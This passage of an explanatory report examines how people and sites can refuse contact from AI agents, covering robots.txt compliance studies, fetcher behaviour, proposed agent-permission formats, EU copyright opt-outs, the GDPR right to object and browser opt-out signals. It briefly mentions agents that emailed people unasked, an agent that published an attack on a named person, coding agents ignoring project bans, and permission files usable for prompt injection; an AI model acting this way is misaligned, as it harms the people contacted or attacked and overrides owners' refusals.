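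*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 startup websites on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 named no AI crawlers. Startups generally want AI assistants to mention them, so many of these owners may be happy with that. Refusing crawlers can also reduce a site's traffic. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

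The file is also only a request. Under RFC 9309, its rules don't control access, so a server will send a disallowed page to any crawler that tries to fetch it, unless the owner blocks the crawler by other means.

For many refusers, the bigger problem is that only the person who controls a domain can write its robots.txt. Rob Pike's email address came from a page on GitHub, and matplotlib receives its pull requests there, but neither Pike nor the matplotlib maintainers can edit GitHub's robots.txt. In 2024, the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the internet's long-term technical development, held a workshop on AI opt-outs. Participants complained that a platform's administrator may not let its users express their own preferences fully, or at all (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026, *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*).

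They also noted that the rules don't follow content that someone copies to another site. An owner can embed a preference in an image, but software often strips such data to make files smaller. Plain text, such as an email address in a code change, has no place to embed a preference.

The critic's robots.txt file covers only reading, even on her own domain. A crawler that obeys it will stay away from her contact form, but an agent that finds her address on a newspaper's website can email her without breaking any of its rules.

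### Do crawlers obey?

The big companies' crawlers mostly obeyed robots.txt when *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested them on websites set up to ban them. Seven crawlers complied, including OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and Amazon's and Apple's crawlers. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but ignored it.

Less prominent operators did much worse. Of 23 third-party crawlers that served AI assistants, 20 never requested robots.txt and only one both read and respected it. This is a bad sign for refusals to agents, because most deployers resemble these small operators more than Apple, which has a reputation to protect.

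*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* cites a controlled study in which compliance fell as the rules became stricter. A person who wants nothing to do with AI agents would naturally choose the strictest rule, which may be the one least likely to be obeyed.

### Does a ban apply when a person asked for the page?

A user-triggered fetcher is software that retrieves a page because a user's question called for it. The companies that run these fetchers disagree about whether robots.txt applies to them:

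- OpenAI writes of its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, that “robots.txt rules may not apply” because a user initiates its visits. Its OpenAI help page for advertisers, by contrast, promises that its crawlers respect the file and stop immediately at a ban.
- Anthropic states that its bots respect robots.txt and makes no exception for visits that a user requests, according to Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*.
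- Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores the file, and Meta says its own may bypass it, according to *AI crawler directives and llms.txt*.
- The documentation of xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, doesn't address the question, as Chen and colleagues also report.

OpenAI's documentation used to say that robots.txt applied to ChatGPT-User. When Liu and colleagues sent ChatGPT to a site whose robots.txt banned it, it requested the file first and stayed away. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI later removed that wording. Site owners who had banned ChatGPT-User by name still had the rule in place, but OpenAI no longer promised to follow it.

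There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Web browsers don't consult robots.txt, so a person may open a page that is off limits to every crawler. It seems unfair to treat her differently if she asks an assistant to open it, perhaps because she is blind. Bandara, Gore and colleagues argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) that an agent acting for a person should generally inherit that person's right of access. RFC 9309 doesn't settle the matter, because it sets rules for crawlers and doesn't mention visits that a user triggers.

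Almost every agent acts for somebody, so an exemption for anything a user initiates would also cover MJ Rathbun. A narrower exemption could cover only pages the user chose, for example by pasting a link into an assistant. It would exclude pages the software chose after a user asked for something like the year's best novels. One such question can trigger 10 to 40 page visits, according to research that Chen and colleagues summarise.

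### Which fetchers read robots.txt?

Chen and colleagues ran the most thorough test of these fetchers between 15 September and 10 November 2026. They built two websites and put unique codes on each test page. They gave an AI service the address of a page and asked for a code, which it could supply only by reading that page. Each address also contained a tag for the service, so the researchers could recognise its visits even if the visits were disguised. The table gives their results for three companies' developer services. They left out Google's service because it worked too unreliably on the test sites.

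| Company | Name the fetcher gives | Typical page requests per question | Did it request robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| xAI | That of an ordinary web browser | 6 | No request that the researchers could identify |

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page visits. It kept each copy for 60 to 70 minutes before requesting the file again. The researchers also tested ten consumer apps. One requested the file before reading a page, five didn't, and the other four either fetched no page or gave unclear results.

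Both test sites allowed every crawler on every page, so the study shows which fetchers read robots.txt but didn't test whether any of them, including Anthropic's, would obey a ban. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that OpenAI and xAI don't honour robots.txt. For OpenAI this is a fair inference, because a fetcher that never requests the file can't normally follow its rules, and OpenAI's own documentation also supports the conclusion. The evidence on xAI is weaker because its fetcher looks like an ordinary browser and a request for robots.txt can't carry the researchers' tag, so the fetcher could have read the file without the researchers noticing.

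TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, has measured how often bots reach pages that sites have actually disallowed. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers it identified on European sites did so, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*. ChatGPT-User was among the most frequent, reaching disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites concerned. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt isn't enough, but its finding on ChatGPT-User is what one would expect from OpenAI's stated policy.

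Chen and colleagues also found that the services reuse pages across accounts. They had one account ask about a page and then another ask for a different code on it. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the second account got the right answer in every completed trial without a new visit to the site. The same happened every time in the consumer apps ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat.

This weakens the comparison with a browser, which fetches a page for the person using it. A service that keeps the page and uses it to answer other people acts more like a search engine, whose crawlers are supposed to follow robots.txt.

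Reusing stored copies also delays a refusal. Suppose a user's question sends Anthropic's fetcher to the critic's website at nine o'clock, and she bans Claude-User five minutes later. The fetcher may not detect the ban until about ten. Even after that, Claude might keep answering other people's questions from the nine o'clock copy. When Chen and colleagues changed a page, Anthropic's and xAI's services gave outdated answers for a day or more, and OpenAI's did for about half an hour. The researchers didn't test whether a new ban makes a service discard copies it has already stored.

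A site can ask visitors not to store a page by sending a "no-store" instruction with it. From 17 October, Anthropic fetched a new copy of the researchers' no-store pages for each question. OpenAI and xAI ignored the instruction throughout.

### What the newer directives can express

Robots.txt governs who may fetch a page. Most of its proposed successors govern how the content is used afterwards, which doesn't help someone who wants agents to stop writing to her.

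| Directive | What an owner can express | Can it refuse contact? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which pages | Only by closing the page with the contact form | Standard |
| AI Preferences | Whether content may go into AI training or search | No | Draft standard |
| Content Signals | Whether content may go into search, AI answers or training | No | Convention that Cloudflare introduced in 2025 |
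| TDMRep | Whether the owner reserves text and data mining | No | Community specification |
| ai.txt | Which AI uses, such as training or summarising, may apply to which parts of a site | No | Proposal |
| agents.txt | What access an agent gets, depending on its purpose | Not its aim | Proposal |
| terms.txt | Whether a purpose is free, paid or forbidden on each part of a site | Only by closing the page with the contact form | Proposal with a prototype |
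| agent-permissions.json | What an agent may click, submit or do | Yes | Proposal with a prototype |

The official effort is AI Preferences, run by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardised robots.txt. Its draft of 19 August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has only two categories, AI training and search. An owner who welcomes search engines but not AI training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". The search category excludes summaries, so the vocabulary gives an owner no way to refuse an assistant that reads a page and summarises it for a user.

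The IETF group has made slow progress. Its minutes from March 2026 record that it had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary and got little done between meetings. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* shows that the group had already moved its deadline for a specification on attaching preferences to content from August 2025 to August 2026. An "ai-output" category had once seemed promising, but it isn't in the August vocabulary draft. That draft still states that it doesn't reflect a consensus, and it leaves recipients free to decide whether to follow a preference.

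The draft does contain one rule that any refusal system could use. If an owner's statements conflict, the most restrictive one applies. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, cites an audit of 14,000 domains in which the terms of service and robots.txt often conflicted.

Content Signals are already in use. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, designed them as an extra line in robots.txt, such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". In July 2026 it added levels for how much of a page's content a service may use. ai.txt is more precise and could forbid an AI to summarise one section of a page. But it can't stop an agent from pressing a button in that section, limit how often the agent presses it, or make the agent ask a human first.

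Bandara and colleagues designed agents.txt to replace blanket bans with graduated access. They want sites to limit how fast agents can make requests rather than shut them out, so their aim is the opposite of that of a site that wants to refuse agents.

terms.txt is stronger because the site's server can enforce it. Chowdhury gives the example of a site that lets agents read its articles free, charges AI trainers $0.002 per request for them, and bars trainers from its premium section altogether. The server checks each visitor's signed request against these terms before it sends anything. In Chowdhury's tests, this added less than a thousandth of a second. A site could use the same method to close its contact form to agents. But an agent can declare a false purpose, and one that doesn't sign its requests looks like any other unsigned visitor, including a person with a browser.

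### Rules for what an agent may do

agent-permissions.json comes closest to what the critic needs. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, designed it for agents that click buttons and fill in forms. An owner puts the file in a standard place on the site, and can link a different file from any page that needs its own rules. A forum for book lovers might include these two rules:

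```
"resource_rules": [
  { "verb": "submit_form",
    "selector": "#contact",
    "allowed": false }
],
"action_guidelines": [
  { "directive": "MUST NOT",
    "description": "Send direct messages to users." }
]
```

The resource rule covers one element of the page, the form labelled "contact". Software can enforce it without relying on the model's memory or judgement, as a suppression list does in an email tool. An agent usually operates a website through a browser that another program controls. When the model tries to submit the form, that program can check the rule and block the action before it reaches the page.

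Resource rules can be more flexible than a ban. They can require a human to confirm each click, or let an agent press the "Post" button no more than ten times an hour. But the program controlling one instance's browser can count only that instance's clicks, unless the deployer connects the instances. A deployer with 50 instances could therefore post 500 times an hour while every instance obeyed the rule. A resource rule also stops working if a redesign of the page gives the form a new label.

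The rule on direct messages is an action guideline, and no browser can check it mechanically. The agent's software gives the text to the model, which has to work out what the rule covers. A private message to a member clearly counts. A public reply that mentions three members by name might not, even if all three get a notification. Plain language lets an owner refuse things that don't correspond to any button. For example, the forum could add that agents must not send email to addresses they find in members' profiles.

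A model might well ignore such a rule. The coding agents in Yang and colleagues' tests nearly always ignored a ban quoted in a project file. Marro and colleagues also advise developers to treat the website's file as untrusted, because a malicious site could use it for prompt injection. A developer could still let the agent accept guidelines that only tell it to leave people alone.

An email rule would also have to stay attached to the address after the agent leaves the browser. For example, an agent might copy a member's address from the forum on Monday and write to her on Thursday, when the browser is closed and the email tool has never read the forum's file. The agent's software could solve this by saving the rule with the address and passing both to the email tool. Marro and colleagues don't propose this, but it would turn a site's refusal into an entry on the deployer's suppression list.

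They deliberately leave enforcement to others. They expect developers of popular agent software to build the checks in, because agents that obey would be less likely to be blocked, and they expect most deployers to leave the checks on. This is plausible for commercial products, and the researchers have released a software library that makes the checks fairly easy to add. But they give no evidence that sites or agent developers have adopted the format, and a deployer like MJ Rathbun's could switch the checks off.

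### When copyright law backs a directive

Some of these instructions have legal force in the European Union. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means analysing it by computer to extract information. Rightholders can opt out by expressly reserving this use “in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means”. A company that copies the work for mining anyway loses the protection of Article 4 and may be infringing copyright. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations.

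The law doesn't specify a format, and courts have disagreed about what is enough. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, describes several of the cases:

- In Budapest, an appeal court accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.
- In Amsterdam, a court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers.
- In Hamburg, a court remarked in 2024 that a reservation in ordinary language might count as machine-readable. The appeal court called the question disputed in December 2025. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for September 2026 but hadn't ruled by October.

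National laws differ too. Germany requires a machine-readable reservation for online works, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia's law doesn't specify a form. In December 2025 the European Commission began consulting on which formats AI companies should recognise, but it had not published a list by October 2026. The EU's Court of Justice had yet to decide whether Article 4 applies to training language models.

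None of this would give the critic a right to be left alone, because Article 4 concerns the copying of protected works. Her reviews are protected, but her email address isn't a work, and an agent that writes to her isn't copying anything of hers. Matplotlib couldn't use Article 4 against unwanted pull requests either, since those bring new material to the project rather than take any from it. At most, a reservation might make it unlawful for an agent to copy her pages while looking for her address, but the agent would still be free to use an address it found elsewhere.

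The rule is still a useful model. Legislators attached a duty to a voluntary signal without running a registry or inventing a new technology. They could do the same for a machine-readable statement that agents must not make contact, though they should name an acceptable format from the start.

### Whose refusal is it?

Many website owners never wrote the directive on their site. Lawenda checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites in October 2026 and found opt-outs from AI training on 45,837 of them. The rate ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech ones. To find out who had set each opt-out, he compared the sites' files with web platforms' templates and looked for identical files across sites.

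Platform and hosting defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%. Archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops show that the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. The default opted shops out of AI training even if their owners had never thought about it.

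Website owners usually keep their platform's default setting. The AI opt-out appears on 60% to 95% of sites whose platform turns it on by default, but on at most 2.1% of sites whose owners have to turn it on. So a missing opt-out doesn't show that an owner welcomes AI.

If most opt-outs in a country come from one software company, a model provider can argue that they don't express the website owners' wishes and so can be ignored. Lawenda considers it legally unsettled whether a software default counts as the rightholder's decision. By contrast, everyone on the do-not-call registry put their number there or had someone do it for them.

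The argument goes too far if it leads a company to ignore every default. A shopkeeper who read the setting and was happy with it has the same file as one who never saw it. Ignoring both files would override a real refusal, while respecting both would mean going without some product descriptions. The case for respecting a default is less clear when an agent wants to contact the shop. A shop that silently refused all agents because of its platform's default might lose customers who use an agent to ask about a delivery.

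According to Chowdhury, for domains that joined from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks agents as well as training crawlers on pages with advertising, unless the owner changes this default.

Platforms could avoid the doubt by asking site owners to choose. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, an approach Lawenda regards as the best way to tie an opt-out to an informed choice. The owner's answer would also have to appear in the directive. Keller and Thomson note that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from the server, but another format could identify who set it. A shopkeeper's refusal could then carry her own name, so an AI company couldn't dismiss it as her platform's default.

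## Does the right to object under the GDPR bind AI agents?

Copyright law protects the critic's reviews but not her email address. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, covers the address because it identifies her. The GDPR lets her object to a deployer's use of her personal data, and her objection binds that deployer whichever of its agents reads it. But it doesn't bind other deployers, and the GDPR doesn't apply to every deployer.

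### Who has to answer for an agent?

Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person the data is about, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. When the publisher's agent writes to the critic, she is the data subject, the publisher is the controller, and its email service is normally a processor. The agent has no role of its own, because only a person or organisation can be a controller, so telling the agent to stop amounts to telling the publisher.

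The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the same view in its January 2026 report on agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the report's main point, that “AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility”. The ICO holds organisations responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The legal blog Inside Privacy points out that the report sets out early thinking and isn't formal guidance.

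Spain's regulator, the AEPD, went further on 18 February 2026 with a 71-page guide, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Pliauškaitė, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes it as the first guidance this detailed from a European authority. Iglesias writes in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective* that responsibility is harder to assign when an agent acts autonomously or uses other companies' services, so the controller has to plan and document where the data goes. A company that has done this can act on an objection much more easily because it knows which agents, logs and contractors have the address.

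The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, appears not to have published guidance specifically on agents. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the EDPB promised joint guidelines with the European Commission, due in 2026, on how data protection law fits with the AI Act.

When a business runs an agent on a provider's model, the provider is usually a processor. Linklaters, another law firm, summarises the Spanish guide in similar terms. A processor has to help its customer deal with objections, but it has no duty to apply an objection made to one customer to its other customers. The provider is a controller when it processes data for its own purposes, such as training a model on web pages that contain the critic's address. She can object to that separately. At best, this keeps her address out of the next model, but a deployer's agent can still find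 it online.

### Two kinds of objection

Article 21 of the GDPR contains a general right to object and a stronger one against direct marketing.

The general right to object applies when a controller relies on the public interest or on its own "legitimate interests". A controller can rely on legitimate interests without consent, as long as the person's rights don't outweigh them. Most deployers whose agents write to strangers would have to rely on legitimate interests, because a stranger hasn't consented and has no contract with them. The person objecting has to give reasons that relate to their own situation. The controller must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh the person's interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

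A controller normally has a month to respond, or up to three months if the request is complex. In the meantime, the person can require the controller to restrict its use of their data, which in practice means it must stop sending them messages.

The right to object to direct marketing is absolute, so the person doesn't have to give reasons and the controller can't argue that its own interests matter more. The controller must stop using the person's data for direct marketing as soon as it receives the objection, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to object to processing of personal data*.

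A request to review a new novel promotes the novel, so it probably counts as marketing. The GDPR doesn't define the term, and the ICO reads it broadly enough to include charities and political parties promoting their aims. But a thank-you email that promotes nothing and an offer of free code probably aren't marketing. Most of the AI Village's emails would therefore have fallen under the weaker right, and Guido van Rossum's “Stop.” would technically have lacked the reason that right requires. This shouldn't matter much in practice, because it is hard to think of a compelling reason to keep thanking somebody who has objected.

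Article 21(5) lets people using online services object "by automated means using technical specifications" (quoted from *Rights of the data subject*, the corresponding chapter of the UK GDPR), so software could in principle object on a person's behalf. But no agreed specification exists for refusing contact from agents, and it is unclear whether the provision would cover a machine-readable note in a programmer's public profile, addressed to any agent that reads it.

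### One objection, step by step

Suppose a software company in Berlin has an agent tell 500 programmers about its new testing tool. The agent finds a Dublin programmer's email address in a code change on GitHub, as the Village's agent found Rob Pike's, and sends him an advertisement.

The company has probably broken the law already, because the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent before anyone sends marketing emails to individuals. The main exception lets a company advertise similar products to its own customers if every message gives them a way to opt out. According to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, sending electronic marketing without consent or a valid customer opt-out is a criminal offence. The directive also requires consent for marketing calls by automated systems that work without human intervention, which on a plain reading include AI agents that make phone calls.

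The company must also identify itself in the first email, say where it got the address and clearly tell the programmer that he can object. If deployers followed these rules, nobody would have Shambaugh's problem of not knowing whose agent had written to them.

The programmer replies, "Don't contact me again." The company then has to do the following:

1. It stops using his data for marketing. This applies to the instance that read his reply, to its later sessions, to all the company's other instances and to any contractor that sends email for the company.
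2. It erases the data it held for marketing, under Article 17. This includes any profile of him that the agent put together from his code.
3. It tells everyone to whom it has disclosed his data that it has erased it, under Article 19, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If he asks who they are, it has to tell him.

The first step works like an American do-not-call request, which binds the seller no matter which employee took it. The company therefore can't excuse a second email by saying that a different agent sent it.

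Only the third step affects anyone outside the company. If the company gave its list of 500 programmers to a partner, Article 19 requires it to tell the partner about the erasure, but that doesn't make his objection apply to the partner's own marketing. A rival that found his address on GitHub didn't get it from the Berlin company, so it isn't told about the erasure. If the rival's agent writes to him the next day, he has to object again.

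A company that ignores an objection can face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators are unlikely to impose a fine close to that for a single email, but the risk is greater for a company that ignores objections from thousands of people.

### Hobbyists and deployers outside the EU

The programmer's position depends heavily on who sent the agent. The table gives the likely result for five deployers.

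| Deployer | Does the GDPR apply? | Does his objection bind the deployer? |
|---|---|---|
| Company in Berlin advertising a tool | Yes | Yes |
| Hobbyist in Berlin thanking a few programmers whose code they use | Probably not | Probably not |
| Hobbyist in Berlin promoting a paid app to 500 programmers | Yes | Yes |
| Company in Texas selling to customers in the EU | Yes | Yes, but it is harder to enforce |
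| Hobbyist in Texas sending thanks to programmers worldwide | Probably not | Probably not |

The household exemption covers the second deployer. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities, which can include correspondence and keeping addresses (gdpr-info.eu, *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*). The activity must have no connection to a profession or business, so the hobbyist with a paid app isn't exempt.

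It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a hobbyist who sends 500 messages about a free project. The hobbyist isn't running a business, but the messages don't easily count as personal correspondence. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it ruled that a Swedish woman who had described other parish volunteers on her website wasn't exempt, because anyone could read the page. In *Ryneš* (2014), it ruled that a home security camera wasn't exempt because it also filmed the street. Under the reasoning in *Lindqvist*, a deployer whose agent publishes an attack on a named person, as the agent MJ Rathbun did, probably couldn't rely on the exemption for that post. Neither ruling gives much guidance on private emails sent in bulk.

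The exemption made more sense when one person needed several weeks to write to 500 people. An agent can do it in an afternoon, and 500 emails from a hobbyist are as much of a nuisance as 500 from a company.

Recital 18 adds that the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for personal activities, which would include the hobbyist's email service and model provider. But the right to object under Article 21 applies only to controllers, and a company that only processes the hobbyist's messages as instructed isn't one. If the company does act as a controller, for example by keeping the messages to train its models, the programmer can object to the training but can't make the company block the hobbyist.

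A deployer outside the EU must follow the GDPR if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The Texan company is trying to sell to the programmer, so the GDPR covers it. Sending thanks isn't an offer of goods. Looking up one address is probably not monitoring, but following programmers' activity for weeks to choose recipients might be.

Even when the GDPR applies abroad, regulators struggle to enforce it. In 2024, the Dutch regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million. The regulator noted that several other European authorities had already fined Clearview and that the company didn't seem to have changed its behaviour.

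### Can a project object?

The GDPR protects living people, so matplotlib has no right to object as a project, but its maintainers have rights over their own data. One of them could tell a deployer to stop using her name and personal email address, and the deployer couldn't get around this by sending the same messages from another agent. But an agent can submit a pull request to the project without choosing a maintainer or knowing anyone's name, so there may be no use of personal data for her to object to.

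A project's shared address, such as info@example.org, usually isn't personal data either, unless it identifies someone. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent only for marketing to individuals and leaves each country to decide how to protect organisations. The projects with the clearest written bans on agents therefore get the least help from data protection law.

### Keeping data in order to leave someone alone

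A programmer who wants no further contact may also demand that the company delete all its data on him. If it does, it will also lose the record of his objection, but his address will still be on GitHub. The next time an agent searches for programmers, it will write to him again. Legiscope, a company that sells compliance software, warns that deleting someone's whole record may fail to stop future marketing.

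Regulators recommend suppression lists to make an objection last. In its guidance on the right to object, the ICO tells companies that suppressing someone's details is usually better than erasing them, and that they should keep just enough information to respect the person's wishes. France's regulator, the CNIL, tells companies to keep this information for at least three years.

The GDPR's wording supports keeping a list of people who have objected to marketing. After an objection, the controller must stop using the person's data for marketing, but checking an address to avoid writing to it is a different purpose. The right to erasure also has an exception for data that a controller needs to comply with a legal obligation, and Article 21 creates such an obligation. Alternatively, the controller can argue that it has a legitimate interest in not contacting people who have objected.

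The company should still keep as little data as possible. It needs only the programmer's address, the date and the scope of his objection, so it should delete the agent's notes on his career. Hashing the address reduces the harm from a leak, but the entry is still personal data because the company can match it to him.

This limits how well a list can match people. If the programmer's email signature contains a second address, the company can reasonably store both, since he supplied them and the second helps it respect his wishes. The company would find it much harder to justify having an agent search the web for all his other addresses so that it could avoid them, because somebody who wants to be left alone may not want the company to keep a complete list of ways to reach him. It could ask him for other addresses to block, as long as it honoured the objection whether or not he answered.

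Three years may also be too short. The CNIL sets this as a minimum, so a company can keep the entry longer, but if it deletes the entry after three years, its agents could start messaging the person again. The risk is greater for messages that aren't marketing, because they don't require consent.

### Objecting to Meta's AI training

The largest test so far of the right to object in AI came in 2024, when Meta announced that it would train AI models on European users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and Meta paused the plan that June at the Irish regulator's request.

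In a December 2024 opinion on personal data in AI models, the EDPB suggested that a company relying on legitimate interests could strengthen its case by offering an unconditional opt-out before training started, which goes further than Article 21 requires. When Meta revived the plan in April 2025, it notified users, linked to an objection form and promised to honour every objection, without requiring people to show that their situation was special.

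Meta began training on 27 May 2025. Anyone who wanted to keep all their existing posts out had to object before then, because a later objection applied only to future training. A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia asked a court in Cologne to stop Meta. The court refused on 23 May, citing, among other things, users' ability to object or make their posts private.

The episode shows that a large company can honour objections without examining each one, and can apply them well beyond the conversations in which they were made. It worked less well for people who didn't use Meta's products. Meta warned that it might still process information about someone who had objected if another person mentioned them in a post or shared a photo of them. A refuser is in a similar position when an agent finds her address on someone else's page. An objection to Meta also had no effect on other AI companies,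 so people had to object to each one separately.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Two browser signals show what difference a law can make to an automated refusal. Both are a single line that a browser adds when it requests a web page:

```
DNT: 1
Sec-GPC: 1
```

The first is Do Not Track, a setting that browsers began to offer in 2011. Visitors could use it to signal to websites that they didn't want to be tracked from site to site. No US law required websites to obey the signal. A law California passed in 2013 only required sites to disclose how they responded, so a site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal.

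Companies also disagreed about what counted as tracking. When Microsoft decided in 2012 to turn Do Not Track on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertisers argued that the signal no longer expressed the user's choice. Website owners' AI opt-outs now face the same objection when they come from a platform's default. The group working to make Do Not Track a web standard closed in January 2019 without finishing, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

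In August 2023 the Berlin Regional Court ruled in a case against LinkedIn that a Do Not Track signal could be a valid objection under Article 21(5). The court barred LinkedIn from telling users that it didn't respond to such signals. One German regional court's ruling is weak support for a new signal aimed at agents, but it suggests that a machine-readable refusal could have legal force without a new law.

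The second signal is Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020. Visitors use it to tell a business not to sell their personal information or share it for targeted advertising. California's privacy law requires the businesses it covers to honor the signal. These are mostly larger companies and those that make much of their money from personal data.

California has also dealt with the problem of one person using several devices. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), which amends the existing rules, includes these examples:

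- Caleb visits a site without logging in. The business must apply his signal to that browser, but it can't apply it to his account because it doesn't know the account is his.
- Noelle is logged in. The business must apply her signal to her browser and her account, and must also stop selling her information offline. It has to wait at least 12 months before asking her to change her mind.
- Angela sends the signal while logged in and later uses another device that doesn't send it. The business can't treat the missing signal as permission to sell her data.

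A rule for agents could copy Angela's example almost word for word. If the critic refuses in one email and an agent later finds her podcast address with no refusal attached, the deployer shouldn't treat the missing refusal as permission. As Caleb's example shows, this works only if the deployer knows that both addresses are hers.

California has enforced the Global Privacy Control signal since 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored opt-outs sent through the signal and failed to disclose that it sold personal information, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports that California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation in September 2025 of businesses that didn't honour the signal.

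Disney's case is the most like the problem with agents. In February 2026, Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million after investigators found that it honoured the opt-out signal only on the device that sent it, and that its own opt-out switches often covered just one streaming service on one device, according to IAPP's *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that “businesses can't force people to go device-by-device or service-by-service”. The settlement was the largest under the state's privacy law at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026). Disney failed to carry a refusal from one device to another even though it was one company with its own customer accounts. A deployer whose agents share no records would need considerably more effort to carry a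 refusal between them.

Two cases from November 2026 show regulators checking whether opt-outs work. The vehicle maker Polaris agreed to pay $910,986 after it ignored browser opt-out signals and regulators saw its "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracking tool (De La Torre, *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement*, 2026). The car rental company Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million over claims that included failing to process such signals. It must now test its opt-outs every quarter on different browsers and devices, and publish how many opt-outs came from signals (CalPrivacy, *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine*, 2026). A regulator could require similar tests of a company that deploys agents, such as sending a refusal to one instance and checking whether another still makes contact.

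The signal will probably become much more common. The California Opt Me Out Act requires browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal from January 2027. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) formally proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honour a signal before they load tracking tools for selling or sharing data.

Global Privacy Control can't stop unwanted contact from agents, though, because it reaches a business only when a person visits its website. The Dublin programmer never visited the Berlin company's site, so his browser never sent it the signal. A signal against agents would have to be placed where the agent looks before it writes, such as the page where it finds the address or the public records of the email domain. California's DROP reaches companies whose sites people have never visited, but only if those companies are registered data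 brokers.

### The EU's proposal for automatic signals

The European Commission proposed its own binding signal on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have made websites accept a browser's automatic consent or refusal, mainly to replace cookie banners. People could have set their preference once instead of refusing on each site. The proposal gave websites six months to adapt and exempted news publishers, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026).

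The Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from its draft on 18 June 2026. Nineteen organisations, businesses and academics, including noyb and the European Consumer Organisation, asked the EU on 10 September to put it back. They called it the only simplification in the package that would benefit ordinary people.

The negotiating position the Council agreed on 21 October still leaves out Article 88b, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Germany and France had opposed the signals because they feared harm to European businesses, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The Council would instead require a website to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. If 100 websites each asked as often as that rule allowed, someone who always refused would have to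 do so 300 times a year.

The Council's text would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). Deployers often have to rely on legitimate interests already, so this provision might not change much for an agent that writes to strangers. Rudl reports that people would keep a right to object. That right would matter more if the provision encouraged companies to ask for consent less often.

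None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and could still restore Article 88b. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has settled its position.

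## Would agent identity schemes make a refusal stick?

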